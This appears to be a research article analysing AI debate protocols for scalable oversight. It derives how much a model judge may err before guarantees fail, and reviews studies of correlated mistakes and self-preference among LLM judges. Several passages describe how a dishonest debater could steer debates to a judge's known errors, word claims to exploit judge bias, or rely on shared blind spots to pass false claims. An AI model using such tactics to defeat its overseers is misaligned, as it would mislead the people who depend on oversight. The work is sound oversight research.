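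The soundness proof shows that a strategy for Bob exists, but not how to find it. It starts with a Bob who considers all answers equally likely. Whenever Alice could tell his probabilities from the truth, the proof adjusts them, and it shows that this process soon ends. Nobody could carry out this procedure because every adjustment requires the true answers. The resulting Bob is also large. His size grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step. That is about a billion for ten subclaims and a 90-digit number for the 99 papers. These upper limits may be loose, but they mean that the proof is useful only when each claim has a handful of subclaims.

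Alice has to commit first because Bob's strategy is built around hers. Game theorists call the outcome a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader chooses a strategy and a follower makes the best response to it. Let ε now be both the fraction of questions on which Alice may lack an answer to some subclaim and the fraction on which her arguments may be unstable. The revised proof shows that, at any such equilibrium, the fraction of questions she answers wrongly is less than 5ε, or less than 5% if ε is 1%. The paper's appendix recommends several training updates to Bob for every update to Alice, so that she always faces something close to a best response.

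Barnes doubted in 2025 that the protocol solves the original problem. Barnes and Christiano had asked how to tell a long honest argument from an obfuscated one, and the protocol can leave both without a reward. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't change people's minds much about whether obfuscation is a problem, and added that experiments since 2020 had lacked the statistical power to detect it.

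### Rejecting fragile arguments

Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol in 2026 for the same class of problems. In it, Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, and he no longer estimates any probabilities.

1. Alice answers the main question.
2. She splits the current claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. If the aggregator doesn't turn these answers into the answer she gave for the claim, she loses.
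3. Bob calculates how fragile the decomposition is. If it exceeds an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate moves to that subclaim.
5. After d levels, the judge answers the leaf question. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

Bob measures fragility by fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the study of how many inputs an algorithm must read. He gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight, over all subclaims, that meets this condition. With 66 supporting papers out of 99, he gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, and the total is about 3.9. With 50 out of 99, each supporting paper needs a weight of 1, and the total is 50, so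 a limit of 4 would rule out Alice's argument. The July 2026 revision of the prover-estimator paper proves that a decomposition is ρ-stable exactly when this quantity, measured at the correct answers, is at most ρ.

Bob picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's claim is false, her wrong answers to the subclaims must be enough to overturn the conclusion, so together they have a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ. Bob therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim, even though he doesn't know which ones are false. The same holds at each level, so after d levels the debate has reached a false leaf, or Alice has already lost, with probability at least ρ^(−d).

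For ρ = 4 and d = 3, that guarantees only a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim in a single debate. But an honest Alice with suitable decompositions always wins, so the debate can be repeated and her claim rejected if she loses even once. About 293 debates catch a false claim with 99% probability. The judge then answers 293 leaf questions, compared with about 970,000 in the full tree when each claim has 99 subclaims. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate could handle the same tree with a single question to the judge, but the debaters would have to write out the whole tree.

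This doesn't help with arguments in which every step must hold. In the obfuscated argument with 1,024 statements, each claim splits into two subclaims at each of ten levels, so ρ is 2 and ρ^d is 1,024, and Bob does no better than if he checked statements at random. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better than ρ^d as long as human judgement is a black box.

The guarantee from Li and colleagues is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate in two ways. First, it is a worst-case guarantee, which covers each question separately. Prover-estimator debate has only an average-case guarantee, so its rewards favour a correct Alice over a distribution of questions but may mislead on any particular one. Second, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that each does best by following the protocol whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate,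 Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, possibly in a complicated way. Li and colleagues expect training to be much more stable when a debater's best strategy doesn't depend on the opponent's.

Bob also doesn't have to know what Alice knows. His random choice has the same chance of finding the false range even if she made x herself and knows its factors. But the guarantee for Alice holds only if she can answer every subclaim in the tree and find decompositions that stay within the limit.

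### Where the judge comes in

Both protocols represent human judgement as an oracle O that gives a fixed yes or no to each leaf question. Neither allows for people disagreeing with each other, though the stochastic version of doubly-efficient debate does. In prover-estimator debate, only the reward from the leaf answer depends on anything outside the debate, since every earlier reward compares Bob's or Alice's statements with Bob's estimates. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, an honest Alice has to win every repetition, so one wrong leaf answer can defeat a true claim.

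Real judges don't automatically have this accuracy. Barnes and Christiano found that the crowd workers they first hired judged poorly, apparently because of inattention or weak critical reasoning. They then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly. These judges also had to get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debates would be about questions they couldn't answer alone.

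The judge has a less visible job at every level above the leaves. Both proofs depend on a valid aggregator, meaning one that always produces the correct answer to a claim from correct answers to its subclaims. Li and colleagues also require that people can easily verify that the aggregator is valid. They allow it to reject decompositions that may be correct but are hard to verify, and a debater who proposes one loses. In the formal protocols, the aggregator is a simple algorithm that everyone accepts in advance, but arguments in ordinary language rarely come with one. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's plain-language account, the judge decides in each round whether Bob's new estimates are consistent with his old one, so the judge makes d decisions per debate in addition to answering the leaf question.

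Checking an aggregator can be harder than answering a leaf question. If all 66 supporting papers rely on the same faulty dataset, and the fault isn't visible in any one of them, a judge might approve each paper and the majority rule, and the conclusion could still be false. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that debate may not work for hard-to-supervise tasks because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed making arguments stable by collecting many independent pieces of evidence for each claim, but they left open whether a human judge can tell if three pieces of evidence are independent.

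In prover-estimator debate, as in doubly-efficient debate, O also defines the right answer, so replacing O can change which side counts as honest. Prover-estimator debate adds a consistency requirement, covering only questions for which O's answers would confirm a proof of yes or a proof of no, but never both. If a judge would accept plausible proofs of both answers to a question, the theory defines no right answer to it.

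Charlie Steiner, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's account, asked what happens if people systematically rate claims with a negative tone as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could word them to make the judge's answers inconsistent. Bob would then lose either by disagreeing with the judge or by contradicting himself. Irving replied that systematic bias can make the full computation unsafe before the protocol has any effect. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats training the judges and deciding when to consult them as part of designing that computation.

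The table compares the judge's role in these two protocols with its role in the two earlier ones.

| Protocol | What the judge does | What the proof assumes about the judge | What the proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (Irving and colleagues) | Applies a polynomial-time algorithm H to the finished debate | H makes no errors and fits the problem | With optimal play and unlimited computing power, the right answer wins for any problem in PSPACE |
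| Doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | Checks one disputed step of a complete written argument; if O is random, gives a number of answers proportional to K² | O's answers define the right result; if O is random, each answer is an independent draw and the computation is K-Lipschitz | An honest debater with limited computing power always wins if O is fixed, and wins with probability at least 3/5 if O is random |
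| Prover-estimator debate (*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*) | Answers one leaf question, which carries the largest reward | O gives fixed answers that define the right result; the aggregator is valid | On average over questions, correct answers earn Alice more, if she can answer the subclaims and her arguments are ρ-stable |
| Fractional-block-sensitivity debate (Li and colleagues) | Answers one leaf question per debate, over a number of debates that grows with ρ^d | O gives fixed answers that define the right result; people can verify that the aggregator is valid | On every question, an honest Alice with ρ-stable arguments wins, and a false claim loses with probability at least ρ^(−d) per debate |

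## What remains proved when a model gives the verdicts?

None of the proofs about debate depends on the oracle O representing people. Each proof concerns a debate in which everyone has access to some function that answers short questions. A developer can therefore replace O with the model judge O′ throughout, and the theorem still holds if its other conditions do. But O also appears in the definition of the right answer, so replacing it changes the problem the theorem is about.

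In the caffeine review, the right answer was whatever the plan M returns when people decide which studies have a clear flaw. When O′ replaces O, the right answer is whatever M returns when the model decides. If the model marks every study with fewer than 100 participants as clearly flawed, while people would accept many of them, the review might conclude that caffeine has no effect when people following the same plan would have found one. Doubly-efficient debate still favours the honest debater, but the honest debater is now the one who defends the model's conclusion, and the proof guarantees that this debater can beat one who defends the human conclusion.

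*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proves a theorem about a person questioning a single model. The theorem fixes the truth of each claim separately and includes a term for the checker's mistakes. The debate theorems have no such term, so they don't show how much of a guarantee about people is left when O′ differs slightly from O. The error calculations below address that question. Each is a new derivation from the published theorems and has its own assumptions.

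### Conditions that have to hold for the model

A model meets several of the formal requirements more easily than people do. A neural network of fixed size is a polynomial-time algorithm, as the 2018 theorem requires of its judge H. If a developer always takes the model's most likely answer, O′ is a fixed function. If the developer samples answers and clears the context each time, every answer is an independent draw, as the stochastic version requires. The debaters can also query O′ directly, whereas they would have to guess how people would answer.

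Other conditions depend on which answers O′ gives, so they may hold for O and fail for O′. In stochastic debate, M must return yes with a probability above 2/3 or below 1/3. If M returns yes 80% of the time with human answers and 50% of the time with the model's, the theorem covers the question only with human judges.

The Lipschitz constant K can change too, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it at a particular oracle. Suppose M queries the oracle 101 times on one question and takes the majority answer. If 90% of people answer yes, K is about 2. If the model answers yes half the time, a small change in that rate has a much larger effect on the majority answer, and K is about 8. The number of queries the debate needs grows with K², so it would need about 16 times as many with the model.

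O′ also changes which answers to the subclaims count as correct, and stability depends on those answers. If people would accept 66 of 99 papers as support for a claim and the model accepts only 50, ρ rises from about 4 to 50. An honest Alice would then lose in Li and colleagues' protocol for proposing too fragile an argument.

The recursive protocols also need the judge's answers to be consistent. Suppose the model accepts two subclaims that together imply a conclusion, and two others that together imply the opposite. One way of splitting the question then leads to yes and another to no. No aggregator can be valid for such a judge, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Doubly-efficient debate with fixed answers avoids this problem because M specifies in advance which questions to ask, and any fixed set of replies gives a definite result.

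Even when every condition holds, the guarantee is less useful with a model judge than with a human one. Doubly-efficient debate is meant to save human time, but an honest debater already does at least as much computing as one full run of M. A developer who can afford that can usually also afford to have a small model answer every question in M, which gives the same result without a debate. Recursive debate is still useful because the full tree of subclaims may be too large for anyone to write out, and the debate avoids that work.

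### If the model is close to people on every question

The simplest way to recover a guarantee about people is to assume that O′ is close to O everywhere. For every possible question, suppose the model's probability of saying yes is within δ of the share of people who would say yes. If M is K-Lipschitz at O, then

|P(M returns yes with O′) − P(M returns yes with O)| < Kδ.

When the right answer is yes, M returns yes with probability above 2/3 if people answer its questions. If the model answers them instead, that probability stays above 1/2 as long as Kδ is at most 1/6, so most runs still give the right answer. When the right answer is no, M returns yes with probability below 1/3 if people answer, and the same limit on Kδ keeps that probability below 1/2 if the model does.

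| K | Largest permitted gap δ between the model and people | Human answers needed per question to measure a gap of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 percentage points | 9 |
| 10 | 1.67 percentage points | 900 |
| 1,000 | 0.0167 percentage points | 9 million |

The last column gives the number of answers, 9K², at which the standard error for an evenly divided question equals the permitted gap. A convincing measurement would take several times as many. For a survey-like plan with K = 1, the model only has to be roughly right about public opinion. Nobody could check the condition for even one question when K = 1,000, because that would take several times 9 million answers.

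The table covers only M. A debate adds errors from undetected shading of probabilities and from unlucky samples. The published soundness figure is 2/5, so Kδ must be at most 1/10 to keep the probability of accepting a false claim below one half. Completeness allows a slightly larger Kδ, so the soundness limit applies. For the whole debate, the permitted gaps are therefore 10 percentage points, 1 point and 0.01 points.

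This result still requires the honest debater to report the model's probability at each step. Suppose 80% of people would find a flaw in a study, and the model finds one in 75% of samples. For K = 1, the verifier rejects any stated probability that is more than 1/600 away from what it measures. A debater who states 80% therefore loses if the opponent objects, even though the result permits a ten-point gap between the model and people, and this one is only five. The final answer can still match human judgement because M isn't very sensitive to such gaps.

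A model can also fail the condition by always giving the same answer to a question that divides people. If people split 60 to 40 and the model always gives the majority answer, it gives that answer 100% of the time instead of 60%. This 40-point gap is too large even for K = 1, although a test that counts matches with the majority would give the model a perfect score. If O and O′ both give fixed answers, the gap on any question is either 0 or 100 points, so they are within a δ below 1 only if they agree on every question.

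Sampling can't show that the gap is small on every question. If a developer tests 10,000 random questions and finds no large gap, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of questions drawn the same way have one. But δ is the largest gap on any question, and the debaters influence which questions the judge receives.

### If the model is right on average

Developers more often know a judge's average accuracy. Zhang and colleagues warn that average performance can hide systematic failures, such as those of language-model judges that agree well with human preferences overall but favour answers by position or length. They would allow a model checker in their own protocol only if its chance of passing a false claim stayed within a set limit whatever strategy the prover used.

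In doubly-efficient debate with fixed answers, high average agreement between the model and people is not enough. Suppose M has 1,000 steps that call for judgement, and the model has a 1% chance of disagreeing with people on each step, independently of the others. Debater A defends a true claim and records the answers that people would give. The probability that the model agrees with all 1,000 entries is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, so it would almost certainly reject at least one. On average, it would reject ten.

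The verifier checks only one step, and debater B chooses it. If B can predict the model's answers, as the theory assumes, B wins by choosing a step that the model rejects. If B chose a step at random, B would win only 1% of the time. The model's error rate would have to be about 0.07% for the human-endorsed transcript to survive an informed opponent even half the time, and about 0.001%, or one step in 100,000, for it to survive 99% of the time.

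A can avoid this defeat by predicting the model too and recording its answers instead. Every entry then passes, but the transcript shows what M returns with O′. Whether that matches the human result depends on M. For example, one wrong rejection changes the result if M approves a contract only when all 1,000 clauses are acceptable, but ten changed votes make no difference if M takes a majority vote that people would split 700 to 300.

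The model's errors can also protect a false claim. Suppose A has drafted a contract with one unacceptable clause and can word that clause in 100 ways. If the model has an independent 1% chance of wrongly accepting each wording, there is a 63% chance that it accepts at least one. If A uses an accepted wording, every entry in the transcript matches the model's answer, so B has nothing to challenge.

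These figures depend on the errors being independent. If the model instead misjudged every clause in one contract out of a hundred and none in the others, its average error rate would still be 1%, but 99% of correct transcripts would survive. A developer can't tell from the average alone which situation applies.

### Error thresholds for recursive debate

A stable argument can reach the right conclusion despite some errors by the judge. Suppose a tree has three levels of splitting, every claim has 99 subclaims, and every true claim has 66 true subclaims. Overturning a true claim requires changing at least 17 of those 66. If the model misjudges each leaf question independently with a probability of 1%, the chance that its errors overturn any given true claim just above the leaves is less than one in a billion billion. If Alice can predict the model, she would report a few leaf answers differently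 from how people would, but she would keep her majorities and reach the same conclusion as people.

Errors with a common cause can do much more damage. Overturning the main claim takes 17 changed subclaims, each subclaim takes 17 changes at the next level, and each of those takes 17 changed leaves. That is 17³, or 4,913, of the 970,299 leaves in the tree. A model that agrees with people on 99.5% of the leaves could therefore give verdicts that lead to the opposite answer to the main question, if its errors fell in the right places.

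More generally, suppose the model misjudges each leaf with probability at most ε, and the errors may be correlated in any way. Each level of a ρ-stable argument can multiply the error probability by ρ, so after d levels the answer to the main question changes with probability at most ρ^d ε. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a 1% error rate at the leaves could become 64% at the top.

Such a change might barely show in the verdicts. Li and colleagues consider a checker that asks m leaf questions about a tree whose leaves are all different and whose steps each have a fragility of at least ρ. They prove that some other oracle reverses the main answer but changes the checker's probability of accepting by at most m/ρ^d, if Alice behaves the same way with both oracles. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and one leaf question, that limit is about 1.6 percentage points. The other oracle could be a model judge, though the theorem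 doesn't show that a trained model would make errors in these places.

#### The protocol with random leaf checks

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, an honest Alice with suitable arguments never loses if O judges the leaves. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an Alice who defends a false claim may lose as few as one debate in 64, or about 1.6%. Suppose a model judges the leaves instead, and let e be the probability that it misjudges the leaf question a debate reaches. An honest Alice, who answers as people would, can then lose up to a fraction e of her debates, while a dishonest Alice loses at least 1/64 − e of hers. If e is as high as 1/64, the dishonest Alice might never lose. The honest Alice is guaranteed to lose less often than the dishonest one only if e is below 1/128, or about 0.8%.

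That is the worst case. If the model misjudged true and false leaves at the same rate e, a dishonest Alice would still be more likely to lose a debate than an honest one, by at least (1 − 2e)/64. But the published procedure rejects a claim after a single loss, and it takes 293 debates to catch a false claim with 99% probability. With e at 1%, an honest Alice would win all 293 only about 5% of the time. For her true claim to be accepted 99% of the time, the judge could misjudge at most about one leaf in 29,000.

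Zhang and colleagues' theorem has the same trade-off with a single prover. Suppose the checker performs a check correctly with probability at least c, and a correctly performed check passes a false claim with probability at most q. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). If q = 63/64 and c = 99%, requiring 296 passed checks limits the probability of accepting a false claim to 1%. The guaranteed probability of accepting a true claim is then only 0.99^296, again about 5%, even if the prover answers every question perfectly.

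All these calculations use the error rate on the leaves that a debate reaches, and Bob affects which leaves those are. Even if the model misjudged only one leaf in 100,000, the tree would contain about ten misjudged leaves. If Bob knows of one, he can ignore the prescribed random choice and steer every debate to it. Alice then loses each time if she answers as people would, but if she predicts the model's verdicts, she can still use the stability of her argument to win.

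#### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate has a smaller margin for judge error. The completeness theorem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and d = 3. Each wrong ruling on a leaf question can lower her payoff by a full point. If the model misjudges a fraction e of the leaves that the debates reach, her guaranteed payoff falls to 1/256 − e, which reaches zero at an error rate of about 0.39%.

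This loss can occur even if Bob is honest. In the proof, Alice always bets in the direction of the correct answer. Suppose a leaf claim is true, Bob gives it a probability of 100%, and Alice says "too low". If the judge correctly says yes, she gains nothing, but if the judge wrongly says no, she loses a point. She could avoid losing the point by saying "about right", but the published proof doesn't cover that strategy.

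Wrong rulings can also reward a dishonest Alice. An Alice who answers half the questions correctly can earn at most slightly more than 1/512 with O as the judge, and slightly more than 1/512 + e with the model. Training is certain to favour an Alice who is always right over this one only if e is below about 1/1,024, or 0.1%. If the other Alice were right 99% of the time, the error rate would have to be below about one leaf in 51,000.

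All these limits shrink as debates get deeper. With ρ = 4, each extra level of splitting divides the permitted error rate by four. The deepest debates, which are meant for the hardest questions, therefore need the most accurate judges.

### Asking the same model again

Sampling a model many times is easy, but it only improves the estimate of how often that model outputs yes. When K is 1, the stochastic protocol takes about 20 million samples to check one step, which would measure the model's probability of outputting yes to within about a hundredth of a percentage point. If 70% of people would say yes and the model outputs yes 40% of the time, the verifier's estimate will be very close to 40%.

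Taking the majority of many samples from a judge reduces random error but not systematic error. Suppose a judge's usual answer is right on 90% of questions, and each sample differs from that answer 5% of the time. A single sample is then right 86% of the time. The majority of many samples is right almost 90% of the time, but never more, because the judge's usual answer is wrong on the other 10% of questions.

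If nine people were each right 86% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 99.6% of the time. Real people share misconceptions, so nine of them would do worse. Still, the next person may not make the same mistake, whereas every sample from a model comes from the same trained network. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority. Rephrasing could help when a particular wording causes a model's error, but it wouldn't supply knowledge the model lacks.

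Adding rounds to a dialogue has a similar limit. *Trust but Verify* (2026) studies a protocol in which a verifier questions a single prover. In the ideal version, the verifier becomes exponentially less likely to reject a good answer or accept a flawed one as rounds are added. The paper warns that this doesn't automatically hold for a language model whose training has ended, since it may make both errors on subjects near the limit of its competence. The gap in accuracy between accepted and rejected answers collapsed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. The paper attributes this to the verifier's lack of knowledge, which more questioning doesn't fix.

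### Human judges make mistakes too

People are fallible, so a debate with human judges doesn't guarantee the truth either. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues) argues that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in scalable oversight. The calculations above also apply to people if O stands for ideal answers and O′ for real judges' answers. A person who misjudges 1% of 1,000 steps is as vulnerable as a model to an opponent who knows which steps those are.

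With a model judge, the two errors that Buhl and colleagues limit separately can add up. If people's answers are within δ₁ of the ideal on every question, and the model's answers are within δ₂ of people's, then the model's answers are within δ₁ + δ₂ of the ideal. The total error can be smaller than this, because the two gaps can cancel. On a factual question, such as which version of a library a company runs, a model that can inspect the server may be more accurate than a person, and then differing from human judgement does no harm. But if the question is whether people would find a contract clause fair, their judgement is the standard, and any difference from it is an error.

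Models may also make mistakes unlike human ones, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts for AI agents. If so, knowing where people go wrong would be a poor guide to where a model judge needs checking.

A model judge has one practical advantage in that developers can measure how far it departs from people. Under *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a commenter asked how anyone could verify an error rate for people when many of the questions have no other source of correct answers. A reply suggested that expert teams with more time could sometimes provide better answers. For a model judge, people's own answers can serve as the comparison. The post also notes that the questions trained debaters send to the judge can be obtained from the debaters' behaviour, so a developer could show people a random sample of them.

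If the model and people agreed on all of 382 sampled leaf questions, the developer could be 95% confident that the model and people disagree on fewer than one in 128 leaf questions. This is the worst-case limit for the protocol of Li and colleagues. The limit for prover-estimator debate is one in 1,024, and showing that disagreement is below it would take 3,067 questions without a disagreement. A model could pass either test only if people agreed almost perfectly with each other. If two randomly chosen people gave different answers to 5% of the questions, any model would disagree with a randomly chosen person on at least 2.5% of them, which exceeds both worst-case limits.

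## What changes when the judge shares the debaters' training and blind spots?

A judge that resembles the debaters doesn't violate any premise of the theorems, which already assume that both debaters can predict its answers. Even if a developer used the same network for the judge and both debaters, the model judge O′ would still be a fixed function, and it would be unusually easy for the debaters to predict.

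The judge and debaters share a lineage if they come from the same base model, training data or developer. A shared lineage affects which of the judge's mistakes the debaters can recognise. The table sorts leaf questions by whether the judge and the honest debater would each answer correctly on their own. The correct answer is the one the human-judgement oracle O would give.

| | The honest debater is right | The honest debater is wrong |
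|---|---|---|
| The judge is right | The verdict is correct | The judge corrects the debater |
| The judge is wrong | The debater knows better but loses by saying so, and an opponent can exploit the error | Nobody objects, and the debate confirms the error |

If only the judge is wrong, and the honest debater gives its own answer instead of predicting the judge's, the transcript shows two models disagreeing. A developer can then ask a person which model is right.

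When the judge and the honest debater share a misconception, the honest debater defends the wrong answer in good faith. Its opponent is often a copy with the same misconception. Even an opponent that would argue anything to win has no reason to dispute the answer, because it expects the judge to rule against it. The developer then sees no sign of a problem in the transcript.

Suppose the judge and the honest debater each answer 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no leaf questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10 questions and the judge alone is wrong on 90, so the debater could object to 90% of the judge's errors. If their errors coincide, both are wrong on the same 100 questions, and the debater objects to none. The judge is 90% accurate in both cases, so we can't distinguish them by testing the judge alone. Coinciding errors even look like an improvement, because the judge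 and debater agree on every question instead of disagreeing on 180.

Most pairs of models fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the overlap:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and r is the correlation between the errors. In the example, the formula gives 1% + 9% × r. With a correlation of 0.3, which is within the range of the measurements below, both are wrong on 37 questions, and the debater could object to the other 63 of the judge's 100 errors.

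This calculation uses the answers each model would give separately, so it may understate the problem in a debate. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model is more likely to adopt a wrong answer from another source if it already leans towards that answer. A judge that would narrowly have answered correctly could therefore switch to the wrong answer when a debater with the same leaning argues for it.

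### How often do models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time; picking among the wrong options at random would have given 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

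Models can agree on wrong answers even more often in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so some model could nearly always have objected. But a developer has to choose the debaters without knowing which model will be right.

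If two models both get a yes-or-no leaf question wrong, they must give the same answer, so the relevant measure is how often both are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues measured this by asking 15 open models whether claims were true. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found that two models both accepted a false claim 13% of the time on average. For simple factual statements, fewer than 3% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false. The share was 8% to 37% on three datasets that test inference, reading comprehension and the tone of film reviews.

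Contradictions expose some of these errors without an answer key. If two models each accept both that a program runs version 2 of a library and that it doesn't, both have made a mistake. Such contradictions were behind 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. A contradiction check can't find the rest, because at least one of the models gave consistent answers.

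The models in this experiment had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Reasoning first might make a judge more accurate, but it doesn't necessarily make its errors more independent of other models' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. When the models reasoned step by step, the average correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46.

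### Does similarity rise with capability?

Two large studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) built a similarity measure that counts shared mistakes beyond those expected by chance given the models' accuracies. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise.

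Kim and colleagues found the same pattern after accounting for shared developers. On Helm, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with other models' mistakes about 5.5 percentage points more often, while sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. On the second leaderboard, however, accuracy added only about 1.4 points, compared with 6.6 for sharing a developer and 7.6 for sharing a base architecture.

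Both studies used models from early 2025 or earlier. Kohli's newer panel gives weak support for the same trend. When he kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven developers, the average correlation rose from 0.39 to about 0.44.

Two models can make fewer mistakes in common even as their mistakes become more correlated. If each is wrong on 30% of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, both are wrong on about 13%. If each is wrong on only 5% but the correlation is 0.6, both are wrong on about 3%. When one model judges and the other debates, however, the fraction of the judge's errors that the debater shares is higher in the stronger pair, at 62% compared with 44%. As models improve, debates may therefore reach fewer wrong verdicts while the debaters object to a smaller share of them.

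### Do models from different developers help?

Using another company's model as the judge lowers the correlation between the judge's errors and the debaters', but usually not by much. Kohli, Gorbett and colleagues, and Josef Chen have each compared models within and across families. Chen's comparison, in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), covered 15 models from nine providers.

| Study and test | Error correlation within a family | Error correlation across families |
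|---|---|---|
| Josef Chen, mixed benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Josef Chen, harder questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli, sentence inference | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true-or-false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for two OpenAI models. Public information about how models are related can also be incomplete. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

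The figures from Gorbett and colleagues in the table come from linear probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its text. The correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The effect is small because, under the formula, even independent models are sometimes wrong together, and a lower correlation doesn't change that part of the overlap.

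A judge less closely related to the debaters can also be less accurate. If a debater and a judge are each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they share errors on 4.2% of questions. With a judge that is wrong on 15% of questions and a correlation of 0.26, they share errors on 4.3%. Switching to the second judge barely changes the number of shared errors and adds errors that an opponent could exploit.

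When Josef Chen extended his comparison to 67 models from 21 providers, all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. That is 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% he predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The sample is small, and a faulty answer key would also make every model appear to fail. Still, a developer who measures correlations only between pairs may underestimate how many questions no model in a larger group can answer.

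### Do judges favour models like themselves?

A judge that shares a model's mistakes will mark some of them as correct. Kim and colleagues tested models as judges by using each one's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked some of their correct answers as wrong. Debaters are usually meant to be stronger than their judge, so the judge can reject their correct answers as well as accept the mistakes it shares with them.

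Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation reflected real differences in accuracy, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct and only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test, at 51% against 41%.

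Judges may also prefer the way related models write. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four model families compared pairs of answers, making 9,312 judgements in total. No judge rated its own text. To separate bias from quality, the study compared each judge's support for its own family's answers with the other three judges' support for the same answers. All four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The order of the answers had a larger effect, since swapping them changed the winner in 55% of cases.

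Other studies fairly consistently find that models prefer their own text. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model it tested as a judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every judge it tested on tasks that combine images and text.

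Evidence that judges favour models from their own family is more mixed. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured their own families, but a Qwen judge was harsher on its own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant family preference after accounting for differences in quality, and *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of family preference among leading models.

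In many debates, one model plays both sides, so a general preference for its writing would help both equally, but a preference for familiar text could still favour one side. Awuni and colleagues found that each word fragment in a related model's answer was about twice as predictable to the judge as one in an unrelated model's answer. Accounting for predictability reduced the judge's measured preference for related models by 61%, although this doesn't prove that predictability caused the preference. If judges favour predictable text, they may favour the debater who defends the conventional answer, even when that answer is a misconception the models share. These studies didn't test debates, so this is a conjecture.

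### Why do votes over evidence lose force?

Theorem 8.3 in the June 2025 preprint of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* formalizes the idea of making arguments stable with many independent pieces of evidence. It replaces each question to the oracle with questions about several pieces of evidence and takes the majority answer. The theorem requires each answer to have a high chance of being right, whatever the answers about the other pieces are. According to the preprint, querying the oracle can't establish whether this condition holds. If it fails, the vote may give a different result from the original computation, so the safety of a debate that relies on voting depends on this condition.

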